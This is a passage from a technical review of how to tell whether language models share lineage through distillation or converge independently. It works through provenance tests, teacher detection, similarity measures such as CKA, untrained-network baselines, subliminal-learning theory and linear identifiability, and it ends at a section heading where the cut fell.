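*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the control-model test would have wrongly classified two separately trained models as parent and child, with a p-value of about 0.00001. One was Pythia 1.4B, a research model, and the other was a sibling trained on a deduplicated copy of the same dataset. The two gave the same next token on 79.8 per cent of prompts. Pythia 1.4B agreed less often, on 77.1 per cent of prompts, with a model fine-tuned from it, and on 49 to 65 per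 cent with models from other developers.

Two Pythia models with shared training data but no shared weights behaved almost as much alike as a parent model and its child. Identifying them as related is an error when tracing stolen models, but their similarity helps explain why models resemble each other. Some of it may come from their identical size and architecture rather than the data.

Models with shared ancestry can also have dissimilar outputs. Zhu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities as well as weights, and found that CodeLlama's probabilities were further from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the independently trained original Llama's were. Output similarity therefore gives both false positives and false negatives as a test of weight lineage.

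Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of the training data. Language models memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. If Plover descends from Heron, it should predict the last examples in Heron's training run slightly better than the first ones. A model trained separately on the same text in a different order should show no such trend. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models this way, and in all but six cases the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower. But the test requires the parent's training data in its original order, which few commercial developers would share.

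### Identifying the teacher

None of these methods can identify which teacher a model was distilled from. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, called the reference.

One test gives a set of prompts to each candidate teacher and collects the answers. It then calculates the average loss per token on each answer for the student and for a reference, which is an earlier version of the student. The loss is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. The score is the reference's loss minus the student's, so it measures how much more predictable that teacher's writing has become since the earlier version. The teacher with the highest score is the most likely source.

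The subtraction matters because some models' text is easy for any model to predict. Suppose that Plover's penalty on Kestrel's answers fell from 1.2 to 0.8 between versions, while its penalty on Heron's fell from 0.9 to 0.7. A simple comparison would point to Heron, because the new Plover has a lower penalty on Heron's text. But the penalty on Kestrel's text fell by more, 0.4 against 0.2, so the reference-based score points to Kestrel.

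To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on mathematics answers from three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. They also tested seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1. They then tried the harder task of deciding whether any of the candidates had taught a model at all, by setting a threshold for the top candidate's lead over the runner-up.

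| Task | Models tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the teacher from 4 candidates | 19 laboratory students | 100% |
| Pick the teacher from 10 candidates | 7 public students of R1 | 100% |
| Decide whether any candidate was the teacher | Laboratory students, teacher seen when setting the threshold | 83% |
| Same | Laboratory students, teacher not seen before | 61% |
| Same | Public students, threshold set on the laboratory students | 54% |
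| Same | Public students, threshold set on other students of R1 | 93% |

If a model had a teacher, the method is excellent at identifying which one, but it is unreliable at detecting whether the model had a teacher at all, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Detection is the task that matters for comparing models, because a researcher looking for convergence needs pairs with no common teacher.

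The signal also depends heavily on reasoning text. When the researchers had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy in identifying the teacher fell from 100 per cent to zero. Companies such as OpenAI hide the full reasoning of their closed models, so the method will tend to rank those models too low as possible teachers. It also needs the student's token probabilities, which rules out testing most closed models as students. The laboratory students learned only from answers to mathematics and reasoning problems, and the researchers tested the public students of R1 with similar prompts. A developer could train a model on one teacher's mathematics answers and another's refusals, and a test that uses mathematics prompts might detect only the first teacher.

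Rawat and colleagues also tested three models whose teachers no outsider has confirmed. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, they used its preview version as the reference, and R1 ranked clearly first among the candidate teachers. This fits the release dates, because R1 appeared between the two versions. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also often used unusual typographic characters, as o1 typically does.

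The R1 result has more than one possible explanation. Any change between the reference and the final model, such as a newer web crawl, can affect the score. The OpenAI answers that DeepSeek acknowledged in its web data might explain some of the resemblance. The character test also gave small positive results for three of Google's Gemma 3 models, which the researchers had included as examples of models not taught by o1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying it and helped fund the work, so an independent replication would be welcome.

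The third case is OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. It has no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL instead, which is years older. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible parents. But if o1 influenced both R1 and GPT-OSS, the two would resemble each other even if neither was distilled from the other. The researchers consider the result highly uncertain.

### "Distillation degree" and circular inference

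Lineage can also be estimated from how similar models' answers are. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (ACL 2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues measured what they call the degree of distillation in two ways. They tested for contradictions in how a model identifies itself, and they scored how closely its responses resemble another model's at several levels of detail. They found high degrees of distillation in most well-known models, open and closed, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. Base models scored higher than post-trained models.

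The second measure can't help decide between lineage and convergence, because it treats similar outputs as evidence of distillation. If any capable model trained on human language would answer in much the same way, models that had never shared a teacher would also score high. Finding similar activations in high-scoring models would show only that models with similar outputs have similar internals. Both explanations predict this, so the finding wouldn't establish that distillation makes internals alike.

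Base models scored higher than chat models, which makes the problem worse. Most deliberate distillation happens in post-training, so one would expect the opposite. AI-written pages in web crawls could explain part of this result. Base models may also resemble one another because they all imitate the same web, and post-training then gives each company's model its own style. A base model has no fixed identity either, so it may be more likely to call itself ChatGPT. In the last two cases, the score would be measuring something other than distillation.

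Low scores are ambiguous too. Claude's may reflect independent development, or just a distinctive style that its developer trained into it.

A matched control would fix much of this. Suppose that Plover gives the same answer as Kestrel to 70 per cent of questions. To interpret that figure, one needs to know how often Plover agrees with Osprey, a model as capable as Kestrel that Plover was not distilled from. If they agree on 66 per cent, the excess similarity to Kestrel is four points, and the other 66 could come from convergence, common data or the questions having one right answer. An earlier version of Plover provides a further check. If it agreed with Kestrel on 61 per cent of questions and with Osprey on 60, the excess grew from one point to four during the period when the distillation would have taken place. The control-model test uses the first comparison, and reference-based detection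 uses the second.

The control has to be similar to the teacher in more than capability. If Kestrel writes long answers with headings and Osprey writes short ones, formatting alone could create an excess. Osprey also must not have learned from Kestrel, which is a harder requirement to meet. If it did, it shares some of Kestrel's habits, and subtracting its score removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

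### Labels for comparing released models

With open weights, a researcher can largely settle whether one model descends from another, but nobody can yet certify that two models are unrelated through their training data. To build a benchmark for detecting undisclosed distillation, Rawat and colleagues needed teachers and students with no previous link. They mostly paired models from different American organisations, reasoning that legal constraints limit copying between them, and admitted that earlier distillation was harder to rule out for the Qwen models they added. The benchmark therefore depends on an unverified assumption about how much distillation had already happened.

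Published training records can be wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran their training-order test on Pythia 2.8B "deduped", a model that researchers often use to study training, and found strong evidence that it was trained on the dataset with duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

Model pairs can be sorted into those with shared weights, those with a documented common teacher or dataset, and those with no known link. It is safer not to call the last group independent, because some of its pairs will have undocumented shared ancestry. If lineage makes models alike, these pairs raise the group's average similarity and shrink the gap between it and the pairs with known links. A study that finds no gap may therefore have missed a real effect of lineage. A large gap is better evidence, provided that the pairs with known links aren't also more alike in size and architecture.

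The choice of label also changes how many independent cases a study contains. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in five model families, including Yi and Llama 2. Yi 6B has the same dimensions as Llama 2 7B, but Thakur and Khoury's score for the pair is practically zero, so the two are separate cases when judged by their weights. If their developers used the same source to teach them to refuse, they count as fewer than two independent cases of a refusal direction.

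## How internal similarity is measured

After sorting pairs of models by ancestry, a researcher measures how similar the activations are within each pair. The evidence discussed later relies on CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap, linear maps and shared feature dictionaries. These measures can produce opposite results for the same two models, and most can produce high scores for reasons unrelated to lineage or convergence.

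### CKA, worked by hand

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a score for how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs. The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and records the activations at one layer of each. This gives two matrices, *X* and *Y*, with a row for every input and a column for every dimension. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of the score is

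CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The matrices can have different widths. Rotating a model's space or multiplying all its activations by one number leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose Heron and Plover have only two dimensions each, and a researcher gives them four requests.

| Request | Heron (*X*) | Plover (*Y*) |
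|---|---|---|
| Poison a neighbour's food | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Break a neighbour's lock | 2, −1 | −3, 1 |
| Bake a cake | −2, 1 | 3, −1 |
| Repair a lock | −2, −1 | −3, −1 |

Heron's first number tracks harm and its second tracks the topic, food or locks. Plover's first number tracks the topic and its second tracks harm, with more weight on the topic. Every column already averages zero.

To get *Y*ᵀ*X*, multiply each Plover column by each Heron column and add up the four products. The two topic columns give 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, the two harm columns give 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the mixed pairs give 0. The squares of these entries add up to 144 + 64 = 208. *X*ᵀ*X* has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √272, or about 16.5. *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, so its size is √1312, or about 36.2. The score is 208 / (16.5 × 36.2), or about 0.35.

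Both models perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and requests about food from requests about locks. The score is low because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Heron's activations vary most with harm, and Plover's vary most with topic. If Plover's matrix had been Heron's with the columns swapped and every number doubled, the score would have been 1.

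CKA also has a chance level well above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this level rises with the number of dimensions and falls with the number of inputs. The result implies that if both models' activations were pure noise spread evenly over *d* dimensions, their score on *n* inputs would be about *d*/(*n* + *d*). Two such models with 4,096 dimensions, compared on 800 prompts, would score about 0.84 despite having nothing in common.

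Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates the score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which input goes with which row in one model, recomputing the score many times, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores. This removes chance similarity but not similarity that comes from architecture, because two networks of the same design may process the same inputs alike before any training.

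### Nearest neighbours and linear maps

Nearest-neighbour overlap compares which inputs are closest to each other in two models, without using the distances themselves. For each input, the researcher lists the *k* nearest others in each model and computes the share that appears in both lists. In the example, the nearest neighbour to the poisoning request is the lock-breaking request in Heron and the cake request in Plover. The nearest neighbours differ for all four requests, so with *k* = 1 the overlap is 0.

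The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, whatever the number of dimensions, so overlap is harder to inflate than CKA. When Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of language and vision models, raw CKA rose with the language model's ability (a correlation of 0.86), but the correlation fell to 0.45 after correction for chance. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement of inputs.

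Fitting a linear map is a looser test of similarity than either measure. Researchers find the matrix *B* that makes *YB* as close as possible to *X*, then report the share of *X*'s variation that the fit explains. In the example, Heron's harm number is twice Plover's second number, and Heron's topic number is a third of Plover's first. The fit is therefore perfect and the score is 1, although the same two models got 0.35 on CKA and 0 on neighbour overlap. The score depends only on whether the information is there in linear form, not on how much weight each model puts on a concept.

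A map between two models' activations can fit anything if it has as many free dimensions as there are inputs, so its score means little unless the researcher tests it on new inputs. A stricter test is to run a text through the early layers of one model, map the activations across, and run the other model's later layers on the result to get a prediction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs within a family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. The prediction loss was 11 per cent higher than GPT-2 medium's own when mapping from GPT-2 small, and 39 per cent higher than Gemma 2 9B's own when mapping from Gemma 2 2B.

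A map between two models' activations may find the right match yet have no effect on the receiving model's behaviour. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, a small neural network translated activations between three pairs of models and picked out the correct question from 20 candidates 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. Inserting the translated activations into the receiving model steered its answers towards the right question in 23 per cent of trials for one pair. It had no effect for the other two pairs, where Mistral 7B was the receiving model.

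### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers label each entry, or feature, by reading the texts that activate it most. Unlike a single similarity score, the method could in principle show which concepts two models share.

Matching features between two separately trained autoencoders works poorly. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that separate autoencoders learn mostly different features even when only the random seed differs. A mismatch between Heron's features and Plover's could therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

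A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. Feature 50, for example, is then the same entry for both models, so a researcher can check whether both use it. But if the crosscoder selects the active features using both models together, the models match by construction, so the shared dictionary can create the agreement it is supposed to detect. One such method explained 63 per cent of the variation in a small Gemma 3 model when it selected features using four models together, and 25 per cent when it used Gemma alone.

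Ognev and colleagues reduced this problem by using one randomly picked model to choose the features in half of the training steps. Their dictionary for four base models from different developers explained 96.6 per cent as much variation as separate autoencoders did. However, their training also rewards features that let one model's code reconstruct another's activations, so it favours shared features. The result shows that one dictionary can describe all four models, but not that each model would have learned those features.

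### Untrained networks that score higher than trained ones

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports the largest test of architecture as a source of similarity. It covers 14 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from eight families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The researchers gave the models 800 problems, 200 each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the mean, and averaged the similarity scores over all 91 pairs of models. They repeated this with randomly initialised versions of the models.

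On CKA the untrained networks scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612, and neighbour overlap gave the same ordering, 0.592 against 0.435.

Some of the 0.864 could be chance. The noise level for a model with 4,096 dimensions and 800 prompts is 0.84, and an untrained network may spread its activations more evenly over its dimensions than a trained one does. But chance can't explain the neighbour result, because the expected overlap with five neighbours and 800 prompts is about 0.006, so untrained networks do place the same prompts close together.

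When two untrained networks score as similar, the cause is probably the wording of the prompts. A transformer with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so prompts of similar length with many words in common are likely to produce similar activations within each network. The two networks can therefore match without representing harmfulness or anything else about meaning.

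A CKA of 0.86 between Heron and Plover is therefore not, on its own, evidence of shared lineage or learned convergence. But we can't assume that architecture contributes 0.864 to a trained model's score and subtract that amount, because training may replace most of the initial arrangement with a learned one. In that case, all of the remaining 0.612 could be learned.

### Whether the comparison is fair

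In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer*, averaging over all tokens made almost any two words look identical, because the first token had enormous activations whatever the word was. Reading only the last token avoids this in prompts of ordinary length. Subtracting the mean removes anything that is the same for every prompt.

The comparison between trained and untrained networks is still uneven. A trained model's last-token activations are used to produce its reply, and models begin their replies differently. This source of difference is absent in untrained networks, which have no reply to prepare. Trained models scored 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. At mid-depth they scored 0.944, higher than the untrained networks' 0.864. The paper doesn't specify which layers were averaged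 to get 0.612, so which group scores higher may depend on how many late layers were included.

CKA was 0.000 at the embedding layer, where each token has a fixed vector before any context is added. The paper attributes this to differences in how the models split text. But many prompts may share the same last token, and if all of them did, subtracting the mean would leave nothing to compare, which would also give zero.

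*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* found the same CKA ordering with a different procedure. It compared Qwen2 0.5B with FLAN-T5, a Google model of a different design, and averaged over all tokens except the first.

| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergence Without Understanding* | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Same | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
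| Same | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

The neighbour results conflict. The second study has only one pair of models and used short word lists, which raise the chance level of CKA. It found that related concepts clustered together in most of its trained models but not in the untrained ones, where none of 20 tests was significant, so this clustering does not explain any similarity between the untrained networks.

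Studies of other kinds of networks gave the expected result. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on two different datasets had similar early layers, and that untrained networks were much less similar to them. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled data, were 30 to 100 times more aligned than randomly initialised ones. The last-token study is therefore only weak evidence that training generally makes language models less alike, though it strongly supports running the untrained baseline every time.

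### The choice of probe texts

Every measure of similarity depends on the inputs used. In the 14-model study, CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on easy problems, which at least ten solved. The gap was wider in four base models, at 0.962 against 0.827. The paper suggests that models spread their attention over the whole prompt on hard problems, which makes their activations less distinctive, but the evidence for this is a correlation. The pattern was reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

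Measured similarity also depends on the contrasts within the probe set. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained to sort images into ten classes shared a subspace of about ten dimensions near the output, one for each class. A set of 100 requests for weapons and 100 recipes would probably also produce high similarity, since any model that separates weapons from cooking will arrange those prompts in two clusters. Two models could score as similar on this set and still disagree about every borderline request. Borderline requests are a better test for a common teacher, because how a model treats them reflects its teacher's particular choices.

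### A few very large dimensions

In some models, a few dimensions have activations far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In models with such outliers, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variation, so CKA mostly measures similarity along those directions.

In the Heron and Plover example, adding a third dimension to both models, with a value of 30 for the poisoning request and −10 for the other three, raises CKA from 0.35 to above 0.999. The score stays above 0.999 even if Plover then loses its harm column.

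Subtracting the mean helps only if the large value is constant. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that very large activations stay mostly the same across inputs, so centring should remove much of them. But a value of 8,000 that varies by one per cent still changes by 80, which is more than the largest activation in Llama 3 8B.

*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models before distilling between them. The middle layers of Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B had a CKA of about 0.98, although the models scored 24.5 and 82.9 per cent on a mathematics test. After a fixed projection into the larger model's space, the cosine similarity of their activations was 0.88, but it fell to 0.29 once the researchers masked the dimensions with outsized values. Almost every middle layer of one model resembled every middle layer of the other, whereas in a closely related pair of 1.5B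 models each layer was most like its counterpart. This pattern across layers may be better evidence that two models are related than a high score.

Outsized dimensions also distort comparisons of single directions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a direction for negation in several languages, found that these dimensions inflated the similarity between languages in two of the Gemma 3 models, and set them to zero before comparing. Setting them to zero also makes sense when comparing refusal directions.

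### One direction among thousands

Two models can be similar overall but represent harmfulness differently, or the reverse. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share. A refusal direction is one of several thousand directions and may account for little of the total variation.

A classifier can detect a concept in a model's activations even if that concept has little effect on the model's answers. In the 14-model study, a classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly reached 66 per cent accuracy on other models, compared with 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent on a larger set of problems.

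*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured this difference between model families. The researchers fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B using neutral sentences, then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred detectors kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own detector. Transferred steering vectors, which push the model towards a concept, kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the paper's own criteria. The researchers built the steering vectors the same way Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction, but did not test refusal.

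Testing a claim that two models share a refusal direction requires moving that direction from one model to the other and counting how many refusals change. Doing the same with a random direction of equal strength shows how many would have changed anyway.

### Three baselines

Comparing untrained copies of the models, with the same architectures and tokenizers, gives the similarity score that design and probe texts produce alone. Researchers should compare this baseline with the trained models' score layer by layer, since an average across layers can hide a reversal between the middle and the end of the network.

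A seed replicate is the same model trained again with different random choices. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) used two such runs to set a noise level, and attributed only larger differences to the training change it studied. Those runs saw the data in the same order and differed only in which words and units were randomly hidden during training. To study lineage, the replicate should also start from new random weights, so that it shares data with the original but no weights. A model of another size from the same family is a poor substitute. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that Pythia 2.8B had low CKA with three other Pythia models, while those three were very similar to each other. Replicates are affordable for small models but not for the largest ones.

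The last baseline is a matched control like Osprey, an unrelated model as capable as the suspected teacher. Comparisons of activations need this control as much as comparisons of answers do, because distillation usually makes the student better, and a better model may look more like any strong model. The seed replicate then shows whether the excess similarity is larger than the variation between training runs. If two training runs of Plover that differ only in their seed score 0.80 and 0.77 with Kestrel, an excess similarity of 0.02 is too small to attribute to distillation.

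## Theory of how internals could come to match

A baseline can show that two models are more alike than chance or architecture would make them. To decide whether the extra similarity comes from lineage or convergence, a researcher also needs to know what kind of similarity each would produce. Three bodies of theory are relevant. The shared-initialisation theorem applies to students that start from their teacher's weights, and linear identifiability applies to models with equal outputs. The platonic representation hypothesis, that capable models approach a single representation of the world, is broader and less exact.

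### Students that start from their teacher's weights

Subliminal learning happens when a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, also proved a theorem that could explain it. The theorem covers a teacher and a student that start from identical weights. After the teacher trains a little, one small step towards imitating its outputs, on any inputs, does not move the student's weights away from the teacher's.

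The proof is short if the student minimises squared error. Let *θ*₀ be the shared starting weights and *θ*₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after training. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on a given input change by *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The student is still at *θ*₀, so its outputs are wrong by *J*Δ. One step of gradient descent, with step size *η*, changes its weights by

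*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ.

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moved the same way as the teacher:

Δ · (*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η* |*J*Δ|².

A squared length is never negative. This one is zero only if the teacher's training did not change its outputs on this input, in which case the student has nothing to learn from the input.

The student can pick up the teacher's traits because of the direction of Δ. If the teacher took one gradient step on a task such as recognising digits, Δ points towards a lower loss on that task. A student step with a positive inner product with Δ therefore also lowers that loss slightly, even if the student imitated the teacher only on random noise.

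For example, a teacher and a student might each have two weights. The first multiplies the input to give a hidden activation, and the second multiplies that activation to give the output. Both models start with both weights at 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Training then raises the teacher's second weight to 1.5, which raises its output to 1.5. The student's output is now 0.5 too low, and a gradient step of size 0.1 toward the teacher's output raises both of the student's weights to 1.05. This reduces the distance between the two models' weights from 0.50 to 0.45.

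But the student's first weight has moved away from the teacher's, which is still 1, and so has its hidden activation, from 1 to 1.05. The theorem applies to the weights taken together and guarantees nothing about the activations at any particular layer, which researchers compare when they look for a shared refusal direction.

The student's step also differs in direction from Δ because multiplying by *J*ᵀ*J* stretches the changes that affect the outputs most and shrinks the ones that barely affect them. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) tested this with a teacher whose trait was a known vector added to its activations. A student recovered the vector poorly after a single step, and undoing the rescaling corrected much of the error.

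### Where the theorem fails

Suppose the student starts with weights of −1 and −1 instead. Its output is still 1, so its answers are identical to the first student's. Training moves both weights to −1.05, which brings the output closer to the teacher's 1.5 but increases the distance from the teacher's weights from 3.20 to 3.27.

A student with its own starting point has its own matrix *J*ₛ, and its error *e* includes any difference between the two models from before the teacher trained. The inner product becomes *η* (*J*ₛΔ) · *e*, which can be negative because it is no longer a vector multiplied by itself. In large networks the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so weights in the same position in two separately started models have no common role. If the models differ in width, the distance between their weights isn't defined.

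The theorem could therefore apply to a company that fine-tunes another company's open model and includes the original model's outputs in the training data. It doesn't apply to most of the alleged distillation between competitors. If Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers, as Anthropic claims, the theorem gives no reason to expect Qwen's weights or activations to approach Claude's.

Even with a shared starting point, the theorem covers only one small step. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), as longer training moves the teacher away from that point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal. Later, the student recovers a smaller fraction of what the teacher learned, because *J* has changed.

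Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The student imitated three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits, using images of random noise. On 78 per cent of steps, its update also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, but because this weak alignment persisted, the student ended up recognising 55 per cent of digits. When the researchers removed the part of each update that favoured digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, but the student still imitated its teacher as well as before.

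The theorem explains language models less well because it assumes plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that this method did not transfer the teacher's vector to the student, and that optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight helped. The paper agrees that subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights.

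### Equal outputs and final layers

Linear identifiability doesn't require a shared start. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that calculate probabilities in the following form, as most language models do:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)).

Here *x* is the text so far, and *f*(*x*) is the model's final internal representation of it, a list of *M* numbers. Each possible next token *y* has a vector *g*(*y*) of the same length. The sum runs over all possible tokens.

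Suppose Heron and Plover give every token the same probability after every text. For any two tokens *a* and *b*, the ratio of their probabilities must also be the same in both models. The sums cancel in that ratio, so taking logarithms gives

(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)) · *f*(*x*) = (*g*′(*a*) − *g*′(*b*)) · *f*′(*x*),

with Heron on the left and Plover on the right. Now choose *M* pairs of tokens. Put Heron's difference vectors into the columns of a matrix *L* and Plover's into *L*′. The *M* equations become *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*). If *L* can be inverted, then

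*f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), with *A* = (*L*′*L*⁻¹)ᵀ.

The matrix *A* doesn't depend on the text, so one linear map translates all of Plover's final representations into Heron's.

The argument needs *M* pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least *M* + 1 tokens. Language models easily have enough. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, while *M*, the length of its final representation, is at most a few thousand.

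The Heron and Plover of the worked CKA example can show how much freedom the theorem leaves. Heron represented the four requests by (harm, topic) and Plover by (topic, harm), with different weights. Suppose their vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Heron's vector | Plover's vector |
|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "sorry" | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| "kitchen" | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

For the request to poison a neighbour's food, Heron's activations are (2, 1) and Plover's are (3, 1). Both models score "sure" at 0, "sorry" at 2 and "kitchen" at 3, so both give "sorry" a probability of 26 per cent. Their probabilities also match on the other three requests. As the theorem requires, a linear map between their activations fits perfectly. Their CKA was only 0.35 and their nearest-neighbour overlap was 0, so two models can have identical outputs and still score low on the measures researchers use most.

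In most language models, each layer rescales the activations to a standard length before reading them. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that a model can compensate for a rotation of its activations despite this step, but not for a stretch along some directions, so the angles between directions in its activations have a definite meaning. Two separately trained models could still differ by more than a rotation, but in practice a rotation was nearly enough to match them. The researchers found the direction that most increases each model's tendency to produce a given word, then mapped these directions between base models from different families. On new words, a rotation fitted on 6,000 words kept 92 per cent of the steering effect that the best linear map achieved. They suggest that models end up a rotation apart because they learn the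 same relations between concepts, but they have not tested this.

The basic theorem of linear identifiability requires the two models to have the same vocabulary and width, and models from different companies usually differ in both. It also covers only the final representation, whereas researchers usually look for refusal directions in earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that their last layers were much more alike, up to a linear map, than three earlier layers were, as one would expect from the theorem. But one developer trained all four models on the same data, so the result cannot show that independent models would match.

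The theorem also relates two learned representations to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that this is different from showing that either matches the factors that produced the data. Heron and Plover could match because both learned the same mistake.

### Close outputs can hide different representations

No two separately trained models have exactly equal outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equal representations. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which soft-label distillation drives towards zero. It averages the difference between two models' log probabilities, weighted by how likely each token is.

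The proof constructs a pair of models. In the first, every token's vector has the same length, and each text's representation lies closest to the vector of one token. The second model assigns the same vectors to different tokens, and each text's representation is moved so that the same token remains the most likely. Neighbouring clusters of representations in one model can therefore be far apart in the other. Lengthening the vectors made both models more certain of the most likely token and shrank the probabilities of the others towards zero. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the best linear match between their representations stayed close to zero.

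A small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar internals, because it gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens, which the proof of linear identifiability relies on. Suppose two models, Heron and Plover, both give "sorry" a probability of 99.99 per cent after "I'm", but Heron's next choice is "afraid" and Plover's is "banana". Users would rarely see a difference, but the two models arrange those words differently in their internal representations.

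Nielsen and colleagues also found similar rearrangements in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one training run and between cars and horses in another. The two classifiers had almost the same loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their KL divergence was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't close. This case therefore shows only that equally good models can differ. The researchers had also limited the final representation to two dimensions, which leaves little room for each cluster to have the right neighbours. In a separate test on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

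Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance between outputs, which compares how log probabilities vary across inputs and tokens without giving likely tokens more weight. If this distance is at most *ε*, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is the number of dimensions. The measure cannot exceed 1, so with 4,096 dimensions the bound is informative only if *ε* is below about 0.0001. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 1.55 apart, so the guarantee is far too weak to apply to chat models.

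In distillation, how closely a student's internals match its teacher's depends on more than the amount of text it copies. Hard labels almost never show a student its teacher's unlikely tokens. Soft labels do, but errors on those tokens add little to the student's loss. Soft labels should still bring the two models' final representations closer together than hard labels do, but neither form of distillation guarantees that they match.

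### Copying a teacher or fitting the same corpus

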